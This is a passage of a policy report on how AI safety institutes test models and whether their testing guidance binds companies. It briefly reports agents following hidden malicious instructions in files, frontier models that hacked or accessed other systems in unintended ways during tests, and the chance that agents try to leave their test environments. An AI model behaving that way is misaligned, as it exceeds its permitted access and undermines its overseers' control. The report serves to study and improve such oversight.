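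The other part of that exercise was harder to standardise. Singapore ran more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on two models, and members marked the answers in languages they knew (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in languages other than English, but on privacy they were weaker in English than in several other languages.

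An LLM judge disagreed with the human markers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. They disagreed most often when the model gave a warning but then helped anyway, and the judge treated the warning as sufficient.

Even a perfectly translated prompt may not test the same thing in two countries. One prompt was meant to get the models to infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canada's markers pointed out that the copyright had expired there in 2016, so the request was harmless under Canadian law.

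### The exercise on AI agents

Nine members took part in the third exercise, all except the United States. In the part on leaks and fraud, Singapore gave two agents 156 tasks in each language. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, describe three kinds of task:

- a user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport;
- a user asks for something harmless, but a file or web page contains a hidden malicious instruction;
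- a user asks for something harmless that is easy to do unsafely, such as posting a list of messages when one contains a password.

| | Larger, closed model | Smaller, open model |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate | About 46% | About 23% |
| Range across languages | 33–57% | 14–35% |

These rates are much lower than those for conversations in February, but the models and tasks were different. The rates also mix safety with competence, because an agent failed a harmless task if it either refused or couldn't use its tools. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English failed because the agent couldn't carry them out. France's team considered a single pass rate across all three kinds of task extremely difficult to interpret.

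Incompetence could also make an agent look safer. In Farsi, the agents often started a harmful task but couldn't finish it, and they sometimes seemed unable to follow the hidden instructions. Canada's team expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

Each agent did each task only once. For a pass rate of 46% in one language, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 / 156) ≈ 0.078,

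or nearly 8 percentage points, so many of the differences between languages could be chance. The report isn't entirely consistent either. Canada's chapter gives the larger model's pass rate in English as 57%, and France's gives it as 60%.

Two LLM judges also marked the agents' work. One judge's marks differed from human marks on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other's differed on 23–41%. These rates were generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In one task, an agent had to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as harmless.

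For the hacking part, the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models on Cybench and on InterCode, a set of 79 easier puzzles. They began with the same settings, then changed one at a time:

| Change | Effect on success |
|---|---|
| Different instructions | No significant effect |
| One tool removed | No significant effect, because agents found ways round it |
| Higher temperature (more randomness) | Worse for one model only |
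| Token limit doubled to 5 million | Almost none |
| Ten attempts instead of five | Little further reduction in uncertainty |

The choice of benchmark mattered more than any of these settings. But the result on token limits may not hold for today's models. Seah and colleagues warn that more capable models may benefit from more tokens, and UK AISI has found elsewhere that higher token limits help with cyber tasks. Seah and colleagues also contradict themselves about which model was sensitive to temperature, naming Model E in their detailed analysis and Model F in their list of key findings.

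Faults in the tests may also have affected the scores. A keyword search found signs of technical problems, such as missing files, in 40% of one model's failed attempts at InterCode and 13% of the other's. One puzzle's instructions gave the wrong file name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. If three countries had used identical settings, they would all have repeated such a mistake.

### Who shaped the shared tests

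*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined what each member did in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Australia ran its own tests in both later exercises, but Adan and colleagues found no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any of the exercises.

Kenya's role in the agent exercise suggests that a method with ten governments' names on it may reflect the choices of two or three, leaving other participants little control. Kenya contributed ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them and scored them with its own instruments. Kiswahili, which Kenya's staff marked, was among the languages in which the judges were least reliable. The records don't show that the division of work caused the judges' errors, or whether Kenya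 wanted a different role.

Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise after July 2025, so the Network hasn't published a test of whether its 2026 document makes members' results more similar.

### The same words for different things

Some apparent disagreements are only differences in vocabulary, such as the American "performance optimisation" and the British "capability elicitation". The Network calls one set of tasks an "evaluation" and several sets a "testing run", but notes that others call a single set a "benchmark" and the whole activity an "evaluation". A report of "three evaluations" could therefore mean three benchmarks or three rounds of testing.

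Other words differ in what they cover:

| Term | Japan | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Attacks on a whole system, including its connections to other software | Attempts to draw bad output from an application, sometimes through ordinary use | Mainly attacks on a model and its safeguards | In AI 800-1, attempts to get round a model's safeguards |
| Safety | Ten perspectives, including fairness and privacy | Five risks, including bias and inaccuracy | Since 2025, mainly security and control of AI | Largely replaced by "security" and "demonstrable risks" |
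| Usual test subject | A finished system | A finished application | A model, with or without its safeguards | A model, sometimes working as an agent |

A bank that advertises its chatbot as "red-teamed" could thus have tested its database connections under Japan's guide, but only its answers under Singapore's.

Japan has tried to map its terms and advice onto American ones. In September 2024, its institute published a comparison of Japan's AI Guidelines for Business with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide to managing AI risks. DataGuidance's *Japan* summarises the main differences:

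| Subject | NIST framework | Japanese guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on AI systems | A risk, with red-teaming as a suggested response | A risk, with less emphasis on red-teaming |
| Monitoring after release | Recommended | Recommended, with incentives to report problems |
| Experts from different fields | Emphasised | Not emphasised |
| Model drift (performance that changes over time) | A risk that calls for regular monitoring | A risk, without the same advice on monitoring |

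The two countries give similar advice on red-teaming and outside expertise, but in different documents. Japan's advice is in its institute's red-teaming guide, published in the same month as this comparison. Read alone, the comparison could suggest that Japan gives less weight to both.

### Disagreement or a different audience?

Japan and Singapore both write for companies with finished applications, but only Singapore asks them to set a pass mark before testing. Since the two guides have the same audience, this difference is a real disagreement.

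The Singaporean and Japanese guides' different uses of "red-teaming" matter less, because a company that follows Singapore's guide and also hires cybersecurity testers can check much of what a Japanese red team would.

British and American advice on method is very similar, and the two institutes wrote some of it together. The two countries differ more on the purpose of the cooperation. The UK government presents the Network as a way to build trust in AI so that more people adopt it. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls the consensus "preliminary" and says it reflects many of CAISI's own efforts. It also says that CAISI will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" and takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

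These aims may affect which models an institute tests and what it looks for, but they don't change how it should calculate a margin of error. CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, for example, measured censorship, for which the Network has published no common method.

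## Does anyone have to follow this guidance?

In Japan, Singapore, the UK and the US, a company doesn't break the law just by ignoring one of these guides. The guides are soft law, published rules of conduct that aren't binding but can still have legal effects. A legislature can refer to them in a statute, a buyer can write them into a contract, and a judge can consider them when deciding whether a company was careful enough.

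### What each institute can demand

Companies can choose whether to follow Japan's red-teaming guide, but the red teams of those that do must cover its seven perspectives. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted AISI Guide to red teaming methodology on AI safety* lists the guide as a "testing requirement", but this is only the database's category, and the same entry describes the guide's aim as helping developers find and fix weaknesses.

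Japan's parliament also passed an AI law, the AI Promotion Act, in May 2025. Companies that develop, supply or use AI must cooperate with the government's AI measures. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give the companies guidance, but the act imposes no fines. The act also requires the government to prepare guidelines in line with international norms. If those guidelines referred companies to the Japan AI Safety Institute's guides, a company that ignored the guides might be breaching its duty to cooperate, but officials could do little beyond advising or criticising it.

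In Singapore, the Starter Kit is voluntary even though its publisher, IMDA, is a regulator. The Singapore AI Safety Institute is a research body at a university and has no power over companies.

The British government created UK AISI inside a department, without an act of Parliament. The government promised in the July 2024 King's Speech to seek legislation covering developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. UK AISI has therefore relied on companies' consent to test their models, and Anthropic was able to release Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first.

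The American institute has a similarly weak legal basis. One commerce secretary set it up, and another renamed it and rewrote its mission in 2025 without a vote in Congress. In 2024, committees in both houses approved bills that would have established it in statute, but Congress passed neither. Both bills would have kept its guidance voluntary. A statute establishing the institute would make it harder to close or redirect, but wouldn't by itself let staff demand a model from a company that refused.

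### Laws that refer to standards or good practice

The most direct way to make guidance binding is to refer to it in a law. Legislators can name a particular guide, or use a general phrase such as "best practices" and leave regulators and courts to decide what the phrase covers.

California took the second approach in its frontier AI law, SB 53, signed in September 2025. Large developers must publish a safety framework and describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". This passage doesn't name any institute's guide. But developers must comply with the frameworks they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. A developer that promised in its framework to follow AI 800-2, NIST's voluntary draft, would therefore be required to follow it.

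SB 53 also allows California's Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal guidance document if its standards for reporting incidents are at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standards instead, but it breaks California law if it fails to meet them. The American agencies' October 2026 practices for control incidents cover part of the same subject, but they are probably too loose to qualify because they let each organisation set its own criteria. California generally requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days.

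New York followed in December 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law. These state laws may not last in their present form. The law firm Pillsbury reported in June 2026 that a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws.

The European Union has gone further on testing. Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and to conduct and document adversarial testing. The Network's document on automated evaluation could help show what the state of the art is, especially since the EU is a member of the Network, but a developer could still argue that a newer method was better.

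### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company that follows specified practices from some legal penalty. It rewards companies for following guidance without requiring them to do so.

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, signed in June 2025, gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through red-teaming. The company also has a defence if it discovers the violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's generative AI profile, a supplement to the AI Risk Management Framework, or with another recognised framework. The profile is a general guide to managing risk, so the Act's reference to it doesn't make the newer drafts on benchmarks and uplift safe harbours.

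If running a red-team exercise were enough to escape liability, a bank might hire unskilled attackers for an afternoon. Texas avoids part of this problem because its defence applies only when the red-teaming finds the violation. However, that defence doesn't help a company whose careful testers missed the fault.

### Government purchasing

A government can also make guidance a condition of doing business with it. CAISI signed a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies. NIST says the agreement will support AI evaluation during procurement for USAi, a platform that gives federal agencies access to AI models.

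The memorandum is an agreement between two agencies, so it doesn't bind suppliers. It could affect them if GSA rejected models that did badly in an evaluation, or wrote evaluation terms into its contracts. NIST also wrote AI 800-2 partly to inform AI procurement, so a purchasing officer could ask every bidder for the same settings, question-level results and margins of error. Bidders would have a commercial reason to provide them, but a company that didn't want federal business could ignore the request.

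### Private contracts

Private buyers can do the same. The bank could require the supplier of its chatbot's model to follow AI 800-2, and sue for breach of contract if the supplier didn't. But a clause that said only "the supplier will comply with AI 800-2" would be weak, because CAISI asks evaluators to "consider" reporting results for individual questions. The supplier could consider this, decide against it, and plausibly claim to have complied.

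The bank would do better to specify what it wants:

- the dated version of the model that the supplier tested;
- the result for every question, with the prompts and settings;
- the number of attempts at each question;
- a new test within a month of any change to the model.

The contract should also identify the version of the guide. AI 800-2 is still a draft, and the Japan AI Safety Institute has revised its evaluation guide twice since March 2025. If the contract refers to "the current version", the supplier's duties can change without either party agreeing, but if it refers to the January 2026 draft, the bank may be left with outdated advice.

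The institutes use contracts too. CAISI has a research and development agreement with the non-profit OpenMined, and the 2024 tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 took place under agreements with the developers. Such an agreement can create obligations, but only for those who sign it. Readers can't tell from the 2024 reports whether either developer could have ended the testing at will.

### Standards, regulators and courts

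An international standards body can turn advice from several countries into a common standard. The standard is usually also voluntary, but companies can pay an independent body to certify that they meet it, and buyers or legislators can then require the certificate. Certification needs more precise wording than most of the guides have. For example, Japan's guide recommends repeating attacks "several times", which is too vague for an auditor to check, whereas an auditor could check a minimum of 20 repetitions.

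Sector regulators have more immediate influence over a company like the bank. In November 2025, Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), consulted on guidelines for managing AI risks in financial institutions. A bank that ignores MAS guidelines doesn't commit an offence, but MAS can take this into account when it assesses how risky the bank is. A bank could conveniently use records from a Starter Kit test to show MAS that it had tested a chatbot properly, even if MAS never required that kit.

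Courts may use guidance as evidence of what reasonable care requires. Suppose a bank's chatbot reveals a customer's account details because of a command hidden in a document. The customer sues for negligence and shows that IMDA and the Japan AI Safety Institute had both published advice on testing for such attacks. The bank could have run the test cheaply but didn't. The guides wouldn't bind the judge, but they would make it harder for the bank to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack. Following a guide would help the bank's defence but wouldn't guarantee success, especially if the guide was out of date.

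Four non-profits are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in an American court over the risks of cyberattacks and catastrophe, according to Nagle (2026) in *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*. If the court has to decide what careful development looks like, the non-profits could cite advice from the institutes that a company didn't follow, and the company could reply that NIST had called the advice voluntary and preliminary.

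### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, the two-page text sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

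1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends), including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
2. an internal team that checks whether these controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who does the same;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives their reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

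The companies should also make sure their models don't hack or access other systems in unintended ways, as several had done during tests that summer.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although according to its text it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

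The accord had no dates at first. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for its technical controls |
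| End of January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for the controls in place, and try to have independent board members meet to check that it is keeping to the accord |

The deadlines are in an awkward order. Companies have to hire auditors a month before they need to have the standards that the auditors will presumably check. Board committees are then supposed to review compliance by the day the standards are due, when the auditors may have little to report. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

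The standards are a larger problem. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes a White House statement that calls them "minimum internal standards", which suggests that each company will write its own. Neither the four layers Mascellino describes nor the December deadlines require auditors to use a guide from NIST or any other institute.

Without a common method, two companies could both pass an audit after very different tests. Suppose each company's agent tries to leave its test environment in 1% of runs. The first company's standard calls for 10 runs, and the chance of seeing no attempt is

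0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90.

The second company's standard requires 300 runs, which reduces the chance of missing the problem to about 5%. An auditor could truthfully report that both companies had met their own standards, although the first would probably have missed the problem.

The October practices from NIST and the two security agencies could fill some of this gap. They came out 17 days after the signing and cover the same risk of models accessing outside systems. They also recommend working with independent auditors, who could check a company's controls against the ten practices. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, but they would still have to agree on a number of test runs, because the practices don't specify one either.

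Auditors also need scrutiny. In an opinion piece for Fortune, *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai asks "Who audits the AI auditors?" and describes a "giant loophole" in the deal. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and so could profit from stricter rules for auditors. The question is still a good one, because a company that chooses and pays its auditor may prefer a less demanding one. Publishing the auditor's method, access and fees would let outsiders judge how independent the audit was.

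### The American criteria that nobody outside can read

CAISI publishes its advice on testing, but other parts of the American government have a separate process, with secret criteria, for reviewing frontier models before release. That process comes from *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026.

The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to do two things. They had to develop classified benchmarks of models' cyber abilities, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework for developers, which works roughly like this:

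1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building is covered.
2. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose these partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences before a wider release.

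NIST has only a consulting role in the designation of models, through the Secretary of Commerce. A developer could therefore follow all of NIST's public advice on benchmarks and still not know whether the NSA would designate its model.

The final order bars using this section to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

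Lawyers nevertheless expected the framework to pressure companies. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes it as "voluntary in form" but with "significant institutional architecture" behind it. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* advises developers that participation may become an industry norm. OpenAI announced within days that it would comply (Dent, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*, 2026). Once one leading company takes part, a rival that refuses may have to explain why to customers, investors and officials.

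An official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House still hadn't published it as of 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

### The lawsuit over the records

In August, the non-profit Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the process. On 1 September it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and the Commerce and Treasury departments to enforce the request. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* quotes the group's description of the process as a "secret de facto regulatory regime".

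The government's first response was 132 pages, nearly all blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond the names of two officials. The government and Protect Democracy then agreed in September to narrow the request, but on 30 October the government said it would withhold all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

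The government's letter came with an index of the withheld records, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises:

| Records | Pages | Date in 2026 | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and confidential advice within government |
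| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | Confidential advice within government |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

The messages in this index identify partners that had been "cleared" for early access to a covered model, and the first is dated five weeks before the framework. The government therefore seems to have helped decide who got early access before it finished writing the rules. The index doesn't show whether the government ever blocked a partner that a developer wanted, or delayed a release.

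The government says disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That is a plausible reason to hide the benchmark questions and the exact threshold. A foreign developer could learn from them which abilities worry the NSA most, and any developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. It is a weaker reason to hide how long a review takes, whether a developer can appeal, or what happens to a company that declines. The government also says it can't separate any releasable part from the rest, and Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on that claim.

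Protect Democracy fears favouritism. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, writes that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products, and that the administration has retaliated against AI companies before. The claim about choosing companies goes further than the evidence, because the order has no licensing power and nobody outside has read the framework. But the secrecy prevents the government from showing that the process is as voluntary as the order says. If a company delays a model for a month after an NSA review, outsiders can't tell whether it chose to wait or feared the consequences of going ahead.

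The lawsuit seeks access to records, so a victory for Protect Democracy would not end the reviews. But it could let developers, Congress and the public compare the secret criteria with NIST's published advice.

### Should testing methods be compulsory yet?

The best argument for binding rules is that voluntary ones can put careful testers at a disadvantage. Suppose two developers have equally capable models. One spends a month on elicitation and reports that its model can solve 50% of a set of hacking tasks. The other tries a plain prompt and reports 30%. The careful developer's model looks more dangerous, so that developer may have to pay for stronger safeguards or delay its release. If the rules required the same effort from both, neither would gain by testing badly.

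Voluntary guidance also leaves the public dependent on companies whose interests may change. A developer can give an institute early access to one model and refuse it for the next, as UK AISI has found. A legal right of access would let the institute plan its work and prevent companies from offering only the models they expect to do well.

But the methods are still changing quickly, and some of the published advice is wrong. A footnote in Singapore's Starter Kit, for example, gives far too low a number of prompts for detecting rare failures. If a regulator had copied that number into law, a company could have met the requirement with a test that might easily miss those failures, then used its compliance as a defence. A legislature might also take years to correct the number, whereas IMDA can do so in the next version of the kit.

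Rules about token budgets could also become outdated. A regulator who relied on the Network's 2025 exercise on agents might reasonably have set a low token limit for hacking tests. Newer models may perform better with more tokens, so that limit could make them look safer than they are.

Legislators can avoid some of this by referring to the latest version of a guide, as Texas does with NIST's profile. That keeps the law up to date but lets an agency change companies' legal position without a vote. The American institute's mission changed substantially in 2025 under a new administration, and companies might reasonably object if their legal duties could change as easily.

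Compulsory testing might also make companies less open with the institutes. A developer may show its unfinished model to a scientific body that can't punish it, but consult its lawyers first if that body can impose a fine. Having an institute run the tests and a separate regulator enforce the rules would help, though developers would still worry about what information the two shared.

For now, the case for requiring disclosure and access is stronger than the case for prescribing how to test. Whatever method a developer uses, it can state which version it tested, how many attempts it made, whether the safeguards were on and who paid the testers. These requirements would still make sense after better benchmarks or elicitation techniques appeared. A company could still legally run a bad test, such as sending its model ten easy prompts, but it would have to disclose this, so its customers, insurers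 and regulators would at least know not to rely on the result.
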